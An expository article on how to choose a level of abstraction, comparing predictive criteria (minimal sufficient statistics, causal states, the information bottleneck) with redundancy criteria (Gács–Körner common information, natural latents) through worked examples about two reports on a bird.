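# Choosing the level of abstraction: information bottleneck and redundancy criteria

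## What a level of abstraction is

A level of abstraction is the amount of detail a description keeps. A robin on a lawn can be called an animal, a bird or a robin. All three words are correct, but they differ in detail. "Bird" distinguishes it from cats and trout, and "robin" also distinguishes it from sparrows and crows. Any summary of data requires choosing a level, whether the summary is a word, a statistic or the internal state of a trained neural network. There are several mathematical criteria for this choice. Under some, the summary keeps information that helps predict something else. Under others, it keeps information that can be recovered from each of several observations separately. The two kinds of criteria sometimes select different levels for the same data.

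### Why "bird"

People clearly prefer some levels of abstraction to others. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, had 200 students list the attributes of things named at three levels, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. "Furniture" got three attributes, chairs, tables and lamps averaged nine, and narrower classes such as kitchen chairs averaged 10.3. Most of the increase came between furniture and chair. Rosch and colleagues defined the basic level as the most inclusive level at which things have such a cluster of attributes in common. They had expected the basic level for birds to be that of sparrow, eagle and cardinal, but it was "bird" itself, for which students listed 11 attributes, compared with an average of only 14.7 for the specific kinds.

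They explained this by two opposing pressures. People can predict many properties from the name of a fine category, but a coarse category lets them ignore distinctions that don't matter for their purpose.

It is surprisingly easy to write down a formula that captures only one of the pressures. Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, go through the early candidates. One is the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has some feature, such as wings. That is always highest for the most general category, because every winged bird is also a winged animal. Another is the probability of the feature given the category, which generally comes out highest for the most specific one (a robin is more likely to fly than a bird is, since some birds are penguins). Their own measure, category utility, is the expected gain in correct guesses about features from learning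 that a thing belongs to category c:

P(c) · Σ [P(f | c)² − P(f)²], summed over the features f.

The probabilities are squared on the assumption that a person guesses each feature as often as it occurs, and is therefore right with probability P(f) · P(f). If a third of newspapers are tabloids, and 90% of tabloids but only 60% of all newspapers have a cover picture, then the category "tabloid" scores 0.33 × (0.81 − 0.36), or about 0.15. Replacing the squared probabilities with the logarithmic terms of information theory gives almost the same ranking of categories.

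Corter and Gluck tried the measure on attribute lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. It picked the basic category in all nine cases when the comparison population was limited to one hierarchy, such as fruit. When they added an invented category that had no features in common with fruit, "fruit" scored higher than "apple", and the measure picked the basic category in only five of the nine cases across the three hierarchies. They thought the invented contrast was unrealistically sharp, which is fair, but the result shows that the best level can change with the comparison population even when the features of apples stay the same.

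The level at which people name an object also depends on their expertise. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, showed pictures to 12 bird experts and 12 dog experts, each with at least ten years' experience, and asked them to name each object as fast as possible. Outside their own field, the experts, like everyone else, usually used the basic name (76% of trials). The bird experts named birds by their specific kind, such as "robin", on 74% of trials.

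None of this is a defect in a theory of how people name things, but it becomes a problem when two parties with different histories need to know whether they have the same concept. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the examples of people from different cultures, a human and an AI system, and an old scientific theory and its successor. Two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have different internal parts, a difficulty the paper traces to the philosopher Quine. A useful criterion would refer only to the data and their probabilities, not to the level each party prefers, so that anyone who had learned those probabilities could apply it and get the same answer.

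### Partitions, entropy and information

Suppose an animal belongs to one of four equally likely species: the American robin and the song thrush, which are in the thrush family, or the crow and the jay, which are in the crow family. A partition divides a set of possibilities into non-overlapping cells that together cover the set. Sorting by species gives four cells and sorting by family gives two. One partition is finer than another if each of its cells lies inside a cell of the other, which is then the coarser of the two. Species is finer than family, and the single cell "animal" is coarser than both. Some partitions are neither finer nor coarser than each other, even when they have the same number of cells. For example, grouping the robin with the crow and the song thrush with the jay gives two cells, but it can't be ranked against grouping by family. A criterion for choosing a partition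 therefore has to determine which distinctions to keep as well as how many.

Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable X with probabilities p(x) it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

The species has an entropy of 2 bits (equivalent to two yes-or-no questions), the family has 1 bit, and "animal" has 0 bits. Entropy is lower when the outcomes are not equally likely. A coin that lands heads with probability q has entropy h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), which is 1 bit at q = 0.5 and about 0.47 bits at q = 0.1.

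Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. Learning the family leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species. H(X | Y) is zero exactly when X is a function of Y, so learning the species leaves no uncertainty about the family. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from learning Y. Between species and family it is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, whichever of the two is learned.

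Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. For example, a coin might be biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails, with equal probability. A first flip of heads raises the probability of heads on the second from 0.5 to 0.82, because it is evidence that the coin favours heads. Once the bias is known, the probability is 0.9 for a coin that favours heads and 0.1 for one that favours tails, whatever the first flip was, so the flips are conditionally independent given the bias.

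The coin also illustrates two terms that all the later criteria use. The flips are observations, the variables X1, ..., Xn into which the data are divided, usually called "views" in machine learning. The bias is a latent, a variable Λ added to a model to summarise the observations or to explain how they depend on one another. A hard latent is a function of the observations, just as a species determines its family. A soft latent depends on the observations with some randomness, so the same data may receive different labels with stated probabilities.

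### Two reports about one animal

A small example brings out the conflict between the criteria. Two reports describe the same animal. The first, X1, names its species and is always correct. The second, X2, always has the right family but names the sibling species with probability q = 0.1, calling a robin a song thrush one time in ten. The joint probabilities are these:

| First report | X2: robin | X2: song thrush | X2: crow | X2: jay |
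|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1: robin | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| X1: song thrush | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0 | 0 |
| X1: crow | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| X1: jay | 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.225 |

Each report on its own is equally likely to name any of the four species, so H(X1) = H(X2) = 2 bits. For someone who has read the first report, the second is a biased coin: it repeats the species nine times in ten and otherwise names the sibling. That leaves h(0.1), about 0.47 bits, and hence

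I(X1;X2) = 2 − h(0.1) = 1.53 bits.

One of those bits identifies the family. The remaining 0.53 bits arise because the second report is a good but fallible guide to the species within the family.

The family and the species each have a fault as a summary of the two reports. A reader can identify the family with certainty from either report, but the family does not account for all of the dependence between them. Someone who knows only that the animal is a thrush would put the probability that the second report reads "robin" at one in two, and would raise it to nine in ten on learning that the first report reads "robin". The species accounts for all of the dependence, since the first report adds nothing about the second for someone who already knows the species. But a reader of the second report alone cannot be sure of the species. The criteria differ in how much weight they give to each fault.

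### Two ideas about what to keep

One criterion keeps whatever in one variable helps predict another and drops the rest. A rival criterion, redundancy, keeps only what a reader could learn from any one of the observations alone. When the task is to predict the second report from the first, the predictive criterion selects the species, because "robin" and "song thrush" lead to different predictions, whereas the redundancy criterion selects the family.

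The best-known form of the predictive idea is the information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) introduced in *The information bottleneck method* as a way to define relevant information. They argued that deciding which part of a signal is worth keeping requires naming a second variable for it to be relevant to. In their example of recorded speech, the relevance variable is the transcript if the aim is to recognise words, and a good summary may drop the characteristics of the speaker's voice. A summary meant to identify the speaker should keep much of that information.

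The redundancy idea goes back to Gács and Körner's paper "Common information is far less than mutual information" (*Problems of Control and Information Theory*, 1973). A recent tutorial, *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026), describes what they looked for as the highest-entropy variable that one can compute from X and from Y separately. In terms of partitions, this is the finest grouping on which both observations always agree, here called the common part. Wentworth and Lorell later called a latent natural if it can be recovered from each observation and the observations are independent given the latent.

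Neither idea removes human choice entirely. Someone has to pick the relevance variable for the bottleneck, and Tishby and colleagues add that there is "no single right solution" to the trade-off between brevity and relevance. The redundancy criteria don't require a relevance variable, but they do require a division of the data into observations, and Wentworth and Lorell assume that both parties agree on one.

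### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Engineers and statisticians had worked with both ideas long before the question of levels arose in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety research that tries to say precisely what it means for a system to have beliefs, goals or values. The question arose there because humans care about trees, cars and other people, and not directly about the quantum state of the world, as Wentworth (2021) points out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. To specify a human goal for a machine, one first has to specify the things the goal is about, at the level at which people think of them.

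The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system. It also holds that these small summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of minds will arrive at approximately the same ones. For example, a gear contains a vast number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. In a box of bouncing balls, chaos soon erases every detail of the starting positions and leaves only conserved quantities, such as the total energy and the number of balls. If the hypothesis is right, the level of a concept like "gear" is largely a fact about the world, and a machine that learned about the world would find it without being taught it.

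Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, separated two claims that discussions of the hypothesis had tended to run together:

- The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, drawn from a fairly small and roughly discrete set.
- The redundant information hypothesis is that these abstractions are functions of information that many different parts of a system carry.

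The gear's rotation speed is redundant because any small patch of its metal is enough to estimate it, whereas the velocity of a single atom cannot be worked out from a distant patch. Either of the two claims could be true without the other. Minds might converge on the same concepts for reasons unrelated to redundancy, or redundancy might be a sound mathematical notion that few minds track. Even if both claims hold, redundancy alone does not single out the concepts. For example, an arbitrary combination of a gear's speed and temperature can also be recovered from every patch, but nobody has a word for it.

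Chan, Lang and Jenner collected mixed evidence on universality. People learn new words from a handful of examples, and researchers have found human chess concepts inside the game-playing program AlphaZero. But networks with the same architecture, trained on the same small algebraic task with data in the same order, have ended up with different internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell read the broader record more favourably and treat convergence as the default outcome. Most of this evidence concerns whether two systems share a concept. It is less informative about levels, since a person and a network could both have the concepts "bird" and "robin" and still differ over which to use.

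That gap came up early, in the discussion below *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. One reader distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis", on which good summaries exist, from a stronger "unique" one, on which each phenomenon has a single natural summary. The reader accepted only the weaker version and pointed to competing schools within the sciences. A second reader thought that a concept can be natural only if it depends mostly on the thing it describes and not on evolutionary or cultural history, which seemed likelier for "trees" than for "justice". This reader also conjectured that when even the natural summary is too large for a mind to hold, what to drop will depend on what that mind values. Wentworth replied to the second reader that which abstractions people use does depend on their needs, but that natural abstractions are approximately discrete. People who live with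 snow may have many finer concepts of it than others do, but each concept is still unambiguous, with no near-copies that someone could mistake for it. This is a reasonable defence of the hypothesis, but it concedes that several levels may be natural at once.

The hypothesis belongs partly to each of the two ideas about what to keep. Information that matters "far away" predicts distant parts of the world, and Chan, Lang and Jenner report that an early theorem of the programme used this notion. The theorem concerned a signal passing down a long chain of variables. At each link, it kept the minimal sufficient statistic, which is the coarsest summary of one variable that predicts another as well as the variable itself does. Redundancy became the framework's criterion only later.

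## Minimal sufficient statistics

A statistic is any function of the data, such as an average or a count. It is sufficient if keeping it and discarding the data loses no relevant information. The statistician R. A. Fisher introduced the idea in the early 1920s for estimating an unknown parameter. *KPD is a weak obstruction* quotes his criterion that a good statistic should summarise "the whole of the relevant information supplied by the sample". The full data are always sufficient, so the interesting object is the minimal sufficient statistic, the coarsest summary that is still sufficient.

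### Sufficiency for a parameter

Let X be the data and θ the unknown parameter. A statistic T(X) is sufficient for θ if, for someone who knows T, the probabilities of the remaining details of X do not depend on θ. The factorisation theorem gives a simpler test. T is sufficient exactly when the probability of the data splits into two factors,

p(x | θ) = a(T(x), θ) · b(x),

where b does not involve θ.

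Suppose a coin lands heads with probability θ. A sequence of ten flips with k heads has probability θ^k (1 − θ)^(10 − k). This depends on the sequence only through k, so the count of heads is sufficient, with b(x) = 1. There are 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 possible counts. The order of the flips is irrelevant because, given seven heads, for example, all 120 possible sequences are equally likely whatever the value of θ. If all values of θ are equally likely beforehand, the full sequence has an entropy of about 8.45 bits and the count about 3.46 bits. If the number of flips is not fixed in advance, the summary must include that number too, and *Sufficient statistic paradox* (Cook, 2020) lists both.

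### Sufficiency for another variable

Often the thing to predict is another variable Y, such as the second report about an animal. T is then sufficient if p(y | x) = p(y | T(x)) for all x and y, or equivalently if I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, give a rule for constructing the coarsest such summary:

put x and x′ in the same cell exactly when p(y | x) = p(y | x′) for every y.

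With a finite table, you can easily find the minimal sufficient statistic by hand by listing the probabilities each x gives for Y and grouping the values of x whose probabilities are identical. Each group has a different distribution over Y, which can serve as its label, so the minimal sufficient statistic amounts to a forecast of Y.

Forecasting Y from T is as accurate as forecasting it from X. The probability p(y | t) is an average of p(y | x) over the values of x in the cell. These probabilities are all equal, so p(y | t) = p(y | x) for every x in the cell, and H(Y | T) = H(Y | X).

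T is also a mediator, meaning a latent that makes X and Y conditionally independent. By the chain rule, p(x, y | t) = p(x | t) · p(y | x, t). Because T is a function of X, the last factor is p(y | x), which equals p(y | t). Hence p(x, y | t) = p(x | t) · p(y | t).

The proof that T is the coarsest summary follows a longer paper by the same two researchers, *Computational Mechanics*. Suppose that another hard summary S also loses nothing about Y, but that one of its cells contains x and x′ with different predictions. Someone who knows only the cell has to forecast Y with a mixture of the two. A mixture of different distributions always has more entropy than they have on average, so H(Y | S) would exceed H(Y | X), which contradicts the assumption. Every cell of S must therefore lie inside a cell of T. That makes T a function of S, so H(T) ≤ H(S), with equality only when the two partitions are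 the same. (Values of x with zero probability can go in any cell without affecting this.)

In the two-report example, each first report gives a different forecast of the second, so there are four cells, and the minimal sufficient statistic is the species, with 2 bits. Merging the two thrushes would raise the uncertainty about the second report from 0.47 bits to 1 bit when the first report names a thrush, and to about 0.73 bits on average. This result depends on the choice of Y. If Y were only the family in the second report, "robin" and "song thrush" would give the same prediction, and the minimal sufficient statistic would be the family.

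The philosopher Wesley Salmon had arrived at the same partition by 1971 as part of a theory of scientific explanation, and called it the "statistical relevance basis". Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that nobody seems to have noticed that it is connected to sufficient statistics, or to have proved that it is optimal.

Exchanging X and Y can change the summary. The statistic of the second report for the first also has four cells and 2 bits, but it is the species named in the second report, which is wrong one time in ten. Two readers who each keep exactly what predicts the other's report therefore end up with different summaries. The number of cells can also differ. Suppose instead that the second reporter never errs but gives only the family one time in five. The first report's statistic still has four cells, but the second report's has six, because "thrush family" leaves even odds between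 robin and song thrush, a prediction that no species name gives. Its entropy is 2.52 bits. The criterion selects a level for predicting one observation from another, and there may be no single level for the pair.

### Causal states

Computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes that James Crutchfield and Karl Young began in 1989, applies the same construction to time. X is a process's whole past and Y is its whole future. Two pasts belong to the same causal state exactly when they give the same probabilities for futures of every length. *Computational Mechanics* describes the partition into causal states as the limit of a series of refinements. The first groups pasts by their predictions for the next symbol, the second splits those groups by their predictions for the next two symbols, and so on.

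Each second, a hypothetical bird either sings a note or rests. After a note, it is equally likely to sing or rest, and after a rest it always sings. However long the past is, only the last second matters for predicting the future, so there are two causal states. The bird sings two-thirds of the time, so the entropy of the causal state is 0.92 bits. This is the process's statistical complexity, the amount of information about the past that an optimal predictor has to store.

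The mutual information between past and future is much smaller in this example, about 0.25 bits. *Computational Mechanics* includes a proof that it cannot exceed the statistical complexity. The two-report example has a similar gap, since the species takes 2 bits to store but supplies only 1.53 bits about the second report. A fair coin has a single causal state and a complexity of zero, because past flips don't help predict future ones.

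The current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state. The states and their transitions therefore form a machine, called the ε-machine, which *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) describes as the system's "unique optimal predictor of minimal size". *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) defines causal states for systems that have inputs as well as outputs, and *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) applies them to rows of interacting magnetic spins. Experimenters have also looked for related predictive states inside transformers, the networks behind language models.

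### The cost of exactness

All these results depend on predictions being exactly equal, so a tiny difference can change them. Suppose the first report also records whether the sighting was in the morning or the afternoon, which are equally likely, and that the second reporter's error rate is 10% in the morning and 10.1% in the afternoon. The eight combinations of species and time now give eight different predictions, so the minimal sufficient statistic grows from 2 bits to 3. The additional bit reduces the uncertainty about the second report by only about two millionths of a bit. Almost anyone would drop it, but the statistic would then no longer be sufficient.

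The minimal sufficient statistic is usually X itself with its values relabeled. If someone draws the entries of a finite probability table at random from a continuous range, the chance that two rows give exactly the same prediction is zero, so every x gets its own cell. In real data, sampling noise will usually separate even rows whose true probabilities are equal. Anyone who applies the construction to data therefore has to decide how close two predictions must be to count as the same.

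Causal states have the same weakness for sequences. Two pasts belong to different causal states even if their forecasts are identical for the next thousand symbols and differ only after that. *Computational Mechanics* acknowledges that a predictor that merged them would be simpler and would forecast those thousand symbols just as well. There can also be infinitely many causal states, forming a continuum or a Cantor set (a fractal scattering of points).

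The information bottleneck relaxes sufficiency by giving up some predictive information for a shorter summary, at a rate that depends on β. Shalizi and Crutchfield defend exact sufficiency because they consider both the linear form of this trade-off and the value of β ad hoc. They recommend the bottleneck for practical compression and causal states for representing the structure of a natural process. That seems right for something like the bird's song, where long stretches of the past are irrelevant. It is less convincing for everyday concepts. People use the word "bird" even though it discards a great deal that would help predict an animal's size, song and diet. Such concepts fit better with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, also discussed in *Computational Mechanics*, that emergent phenomena are patterns that allow a large reduction in complexity for a small loss of accuracy.

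Trimming the best exact summary does not always produce the best approximate one. Wentworth points out in *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023) that a summary that is minimal among exact summaries need not be minimal among approximate ones.

### Summaries of fixed size

Another way to ask for a compact summary is to require that it not grow as data accumulate. The count of heads is one number however many times the coin is flipped. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, two numbers suffice, the sample mean and the sample variance. In the mid-1930s Georges Darmois, Bernard Koopman and E. J. G. Pitman independently found that such cases are special. One of the original papers is Koopman (1936), in *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem concerns independent observations from the same distribution. Under certain regularity conditions,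 they have a sufficient statistic of bounded dimension, however large the sample, if and only if the distribution belongs to an exponential family:

p(x | θ) = b(x) · exp(f(θ) · g(x)) / Z(θ).

Here f and g are fixed-length lists of functions, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. The sufficient statistic is the sum of g(x) over the observations. For a coin, g(x) is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so the sum is the number of heads. For the normal distribution, g(x) is the pair (x, x²).

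The proof uses the log of the ratio between the probability of the data under θ and under a reference value θ₀. For independent observations, this log is a sum with one term per observation. A summary of D numbers has to determine that sum for every θ at once. This is possible only if each term is a combination of the same few functions of the observation, with weights that depend on θ. Taking exponentials then gives the formula above. The Cauchy distribution, which looks like a normal distribution with much heavier tails, does not fit the formula, and the minimal sufficient statistic for its centre is the complete list of observations in order of size.

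The theorem can fail without its regularity conditions. One of them, which a reader's comment noted was missing from Wentworth's post *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, is that the range of possible values must not depend on θ. If observations are uniform between 0 and an unknown θ, the largest observation is a sufficient statistic, although the family is not exponential. Another comment asked what "dimension" means, since a single real number can encode a whole list of numbers. The theorem must rule out such encodings, usually by requiring the statistic to be continuous or smooth. *An extension of the Pitman–Koopman Theorem* (1960) covers discrete observations and parameters, again under an extra condition. Even when the dimension of a statistic is fixed, the number of bits it carries can grow with the amount of data. If all biases of a coin are equally likely at the outset, the count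 of heads carries 3.46 bits after ten flips and about 10 bits after a thousand.

Cook relates that the statistician Persi Diaconis called the theorem's implication a paradox because exponential families are a small part of modern statistics. Wentworth saw the same restriction as an opportunity. *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* drops the assumptions that the observations are independent and identically distributed, and requires only that each variable interact directly with few others, but some variables may then be exceptions to the exponential form. Independent but non-identical variables with a summary of D numbers have at most D exceptions. A network where each variable has at most k immediate neighbours has fewer than k²D. For a circuit of simple logic gates, k is 6, which gives a limit of 36D, a small number if the circuit has millions of gates.

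Wentworth expected most abstractions to have roughly this form because direct physical interactions are mostly local. A concept could then be represented by a short list of features and weights instead of an arbitrary probability distribution. In *Maxent and Abstractions*, Wentworth says the main benefit is that abstractions become much easier to compute and to compute with. The post gives two partial arguments for the form and lists their gaps, including the exceptions and doubt over whether different definitions of abstraction still agree once approximation is allowed.

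Lang later gave a formal proof of the generalised theorem for *Natural Abstractions*. The theorem assumes that a small summary exists, but a theory of abstraction has to explain why a gas or a gear has such a summary and how to find it. *KPD is a weak obstruction* tries to avoid the theorem by replacing independence with the weaker assumption that the order of the data doesn't affect the inference. This allows a much wider range of models, but the compression in its simplest version comes from assuming that only a few sums of powers of the data matter, which is much the same as assuming that a small summary exists.

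By 2023 Wentworth had scaled back the original hope. In *The Lightcone Theorem*, Wentworth still sketches how the generalised result might be used, but writes that the simpler form hoped for a year earlier probably doesn't work. The natural latent conditions Wentworth and Lorell later adopted do not require an exponential family.

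## Rate-distortion and the information bottleneck

A minimal sufficient statistic keeps every distinction that affects a prediction, however slightly. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded to study compression that allows errors, describes the trade-off between the length of a summary and the error it introduces. The information bottleneck applies the same trade-off to prediction.

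### Rate and distortion

Let X be the data and T a summary. T may be soft, so p(t | x) is the probability that x receives the label t. Someone also has to supply a distortion function d(x, t), a number for how bad it is to represent x by t. The rate-distortion function is the lowest rate at which the average distortion stays within a limit D:

R(D) = min I(X;T), over all p(t | x) with average d(X,T) ≤ D.

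The rate I(X;T) is the number of bits per item that the best code needs when it handles many items together. Suppose someone stores a long run of fair coin flips and can tolerate errors in 10% of them. Storing 80% of the flips exactly and guessing the rest takes 0.8 bits per flip. The best code needs only R(0.1) = 1 − h(0.1), or 0.53 bits per flip.

The distortion function largely determines the level of abstraction. An error-free record of the four equally likely species takes 2 bits if any wrong species counts as an error, but 1 bit if only a wrong family does. Tishby and colleagues saw this dependence on the distortion function as the theory's main problem, because an arbitrary distortion function amounts to an arbitrary choice of features. Nobody can write down the correct function for speech, for example, since it would depend on the details of human hearing and on the sounds a listener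 grew up with.

To compute R(D), one minimises I(X;T) + β · (average distortion), where β is the price of a unit of distortion. The solution has the form

p(t | x) = p(t) · 2^(−β d(x,t)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Labels that represent x badly become exponentially unlikely, and more so as β rises. The slope of R(D) at the corresponding point is −β. The formula contains p(t), which itself depends on p(t | x), so the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm (1972) computes each from the other in turn. For a fixed set of labels and distortions it always reaches the global optimum.

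### Relevance in place of distortion

The bottleneck replaces the distortion function with a relevance variable Y. T may depend on Y only through X, and the aim is to minimise

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

A measure of distortion then follows from the mathematics. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two forecasts p and r is

D(p ‖ r) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / r(y)].

The divergence between two forecasts p and r is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes with a code designed for r when p is correct. It is zero only when the forecasts are the same. In the two-report example, someone who has read "robin" in the first report gives odds of nine to one that the second also reads "robin", while someone who knows only that the animal is a thrush gives even odds. The divergence between these forecasts is 1 − h(0.1), or 0.53 bits.

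On average, the divergence between p(y | x) and p(y | t) equals I(X;Y) − I(T;Y), the information about Y that the summary loses. TU Berlin's *The Information Bottleneck* uses this to rewrite the objective as

I(X;T) + β · (average D(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | t))) − β I(X;Y).

The last term does not depend on T, so the bottleneck is a rate-distortion problem with KL divergence as the distortion. There is one complication. In an ordinary rate-distortion problem the distortions stay fixed, whereas here a label's forecast p(y | t) changes whenever its membership changes. The optimal summary therefore has to satisfy three equations at once:

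- p(t | x) = p(t) · 2^(−β D(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | t))) / Z(x)
- p(t) = Σ p(x) p(t | x), summed over x
- p(y | t) = Σ p(y | x) p(t | x) p(x) / p(t), summed over x

The first equation tends to give x a frequently used label whose forecast is close to x's own. The second gives the frequency of each label, and the third sets each label's forecast to the average of its members' forecasts.

The algorithm of Tishby and colleagues starts with random soft assignments, computes the label frequencies and forecasts from them, updates the assignments, and repeats until nothing changes. No step can raise the objective, so the procedure converges, though possibly only to a local optimum. In *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019) know of no efficient algorithm for the global optimum and cite a proof that a closely related problem is NP-hard. The random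 start matters because if all the labels begin with the same forecast, they fit every x equally well and the algorithm never separates them, whatever the value of β.

### The limit of large β

As β grows, the optimal summary approaches the minimal sufficient statistic. Call that statistic S. It loses nothing about Y, so its score on the objective is H(S) − β I(X;Y). The optimal T must score at least as low, which gives

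I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) ≤ [H(S) − I(X;T)] / β.

The left side cannot be negative, so T keeps at most H(S) bits about X and loses at most H(S)/β bits about Y. In the two-report example, S is the species, which has 2 bits of entropy, so at β = 100 the loss is at most 0.02 bits. In the limit β → ∞ the loss is zero, so no label can cover two values of x with different forecasts, and T determines S.

The compression term matters even in this limit. *Optimal Causal Inference* (Still, Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) points out that if one drops this term and maximises prediction alone, every sufficient summary is optimal, including the uncompressed data. With any positive weight on compression, only the minimal sufficient summary is optimal.

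### How β sets the level

For smaller β, the two-report example is simple enough to solve by hand. Let X be the first report, Y the second, and F the family, which either report reveals. By the chain rule, the objective splits into a part for the family and a part for the species within it:

(1 − β) I(F;T) + [I(X;T | F) − β I(Y;T | F)].

Each bit that T contains about the family adds one bit of rate and provides one bit about the second report. The first threshold is therefore β = 1. Below it, the first part is smallest when T contains nothing about the family, and above it, the first part is smallest when T identifies the family completely.

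A bit about the species is a worse bargain, because the second reporter sometimes confuses siblings. Suppose that, within a family, a label gives probability (1 + m)/2 to one sibling and (1 − m)/2 to the other, so that m measures how strongly it leans. The label supplies g(m) = 1 − h((1 + m)/2) bits about the sibling in the first report. The second reporter's errors shrink the lean to (1 − 2q)m, which leaves g((1 − 2q)m) bits about the second report. Written as a series,

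g(m) = (m²/2 + m⁴/12 + m⁶/30 + …) / ln 2.

Shrinking the lean multiplies the first term by (1 − 2q)² and every later term by a smaller factor. Information about the second report is therefore at most (1 − 2q)² times the information about the first, and the ratio approaches that limit as the lean gets fainter. The expression in square brackets can be negative only when β exceeds 1/(1 − 2q)², which is 1/0.64 = 1.56 for q = 0.1. Above that value, a faint enough lean makes the expression negative, so it is better than no lean.

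| β | Chance that the label points to the wrong sibling | Bits kept about the first report | Bits about the second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | no family or species kept | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 1.56 | 50% (family only) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.62 | 25% | 1.19 | 1.12 |
| 1.81 | 10% | 1.53 | 1.32 |
| 2.03 | 5% | 1.71 | 1.42 |
| 2.72 | 1% | 1.92 | 1.51 |
| limit of large β | 0% | 2 | 1.53 |

The family enters the summary all at once at β = 1 and is all the summary contains until β = 1.56. It is also the common part of the two reports, the only information that takes no more bits to keep than it supplies. The species enters gradually, and the label is still slightly unreliable at any finite β.

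The iterative algorithm has the same threshold. If two labels for thrushes start with a small lean m, one round of updates multiplies m by about β(1 − 2q)². At β = 1.5 the factor is 0.96 and the distinction fades, while at β = 2 it is 1.28 and the distinction grows. Close to the critical value the factor is almost exactly 1, so the algorithm needs many rounds to converge. Agmon, Benger and colleagues call this critical slowing down and argue that it affects both rate-distortion and bottleneck problems.

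Plotting I(T;Y) against I(X;T) for the optimal summaries gives the information curve, whose slope is 1/β. In the example, the curve is a straight line with slope 1 from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The slope then drops abruptly to 0.64 and keeps decreasing as the curve approaches (2, 1.53). At β = 1, all the points on the straight part have the same objective value, including a label that gives the family for half the animals and is blank for the rest. No value of β therefore singles out a summary with half a bit. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky and Tracey, 2018) shows that varying β cannot trace the curve when Y is a function of X. The problem persists approximately when Y is nearly a function of X, as in many classification tasks.

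The first distinction may not appear until β is far above 1. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019) gives cases in which an empty summary is still optimal at such values, and relates the threshold to the strongest correlation between any function of X and any function of Y. Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, derived a condition for the later transitions as well. This condition predicted the values of β at which a model began to learn new classes of handwritten digits.

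### Gaussian variables

If X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the whole problem has an exact solution, which Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, derived. For a single pair with correlation ρ, the optimal T is X plus Gaussian noise. If T has correlation r with X, then

I(X;T) = −½ log₂(1 − r²) and I(T;Y) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²r²).

The ratio of the second to the first never exceeds ρ², and it approaches ρ² as r goes to zero. T therefore carries no information until β reaches 1/ρ², which is 4 for a correlation of 0.5 and 100 for 0.1. The species threshold in the two-report example has the same form, because the correlation between the siblings named in the two reports is 1 − 2q.

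Above the critical value, the summary keeps

I(X;T) = ½ log₂ [(β − 1) ρ² / (1 − ρ²)]

bits, which rises by half a bit each time β − 1 doubles and never levels off. With several dimensions, X divides into directions, each with its own critical value 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the fraction of the variance in that direction that remains once Y is known. Directions join the summary one after another as β rises, each starting from zero precision. *Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (2023) replaces Shannon's mutual information with two other families of measures and finds the same critical values. So β still determines which directions appear, and in what order, but the precision of a direction never settles. A continuous quantity such as an animal's weight may have no natural number of decimal places under this criterion.

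### Hard cells

People usually apply a word like "robin" or withhold it, and don't attach it with 75% probability. Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, changed one term of the objective and obtained hard labels:

minimise H(T) − β I(T;Y).

Mutual information I(X;T) is the cost of communicating with a code that can exploit randomness, while H(T) is the cost of storing the label itself. The two differ by H(T | X), the randomness in the assignment, which no longer lowers the cost. The new rule gives each x the single label t with the highest value of

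log p(t) − β D(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | t)).

The first term favours labels that already have many members, so small cells tend to disappear.

Strouse and Schwab derived this rule as a limit of softer problems, and they note that the limit of the solutions need not solve the limiting problem. For a finite table, one can also show directly that hard labels are enough. With p(x, y) fixed, H(T) and −I(T;Y) are both concave in the assignment probabilities. A concave function has a minimum at a corner of the allowed region, where every probability is 0 or 1.

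For the two reports, the single cell "animal" scores 0, the family scores 1 − β, and the species scores 2 − 1.53β. The family overtakes "animal" at β = 1, as before. The species overtakes the family at β = 1/(1 − h(0.1)) = 1.88, where its extra 0.53 bits of prediction begin to outweigh its extra bit of storage. No other partition beats the best of these three at any β. Between β = 1.56 and β = 1.88, the soft bottleneck has begun to distinguish robins from song thrushes, but the hard one has not.

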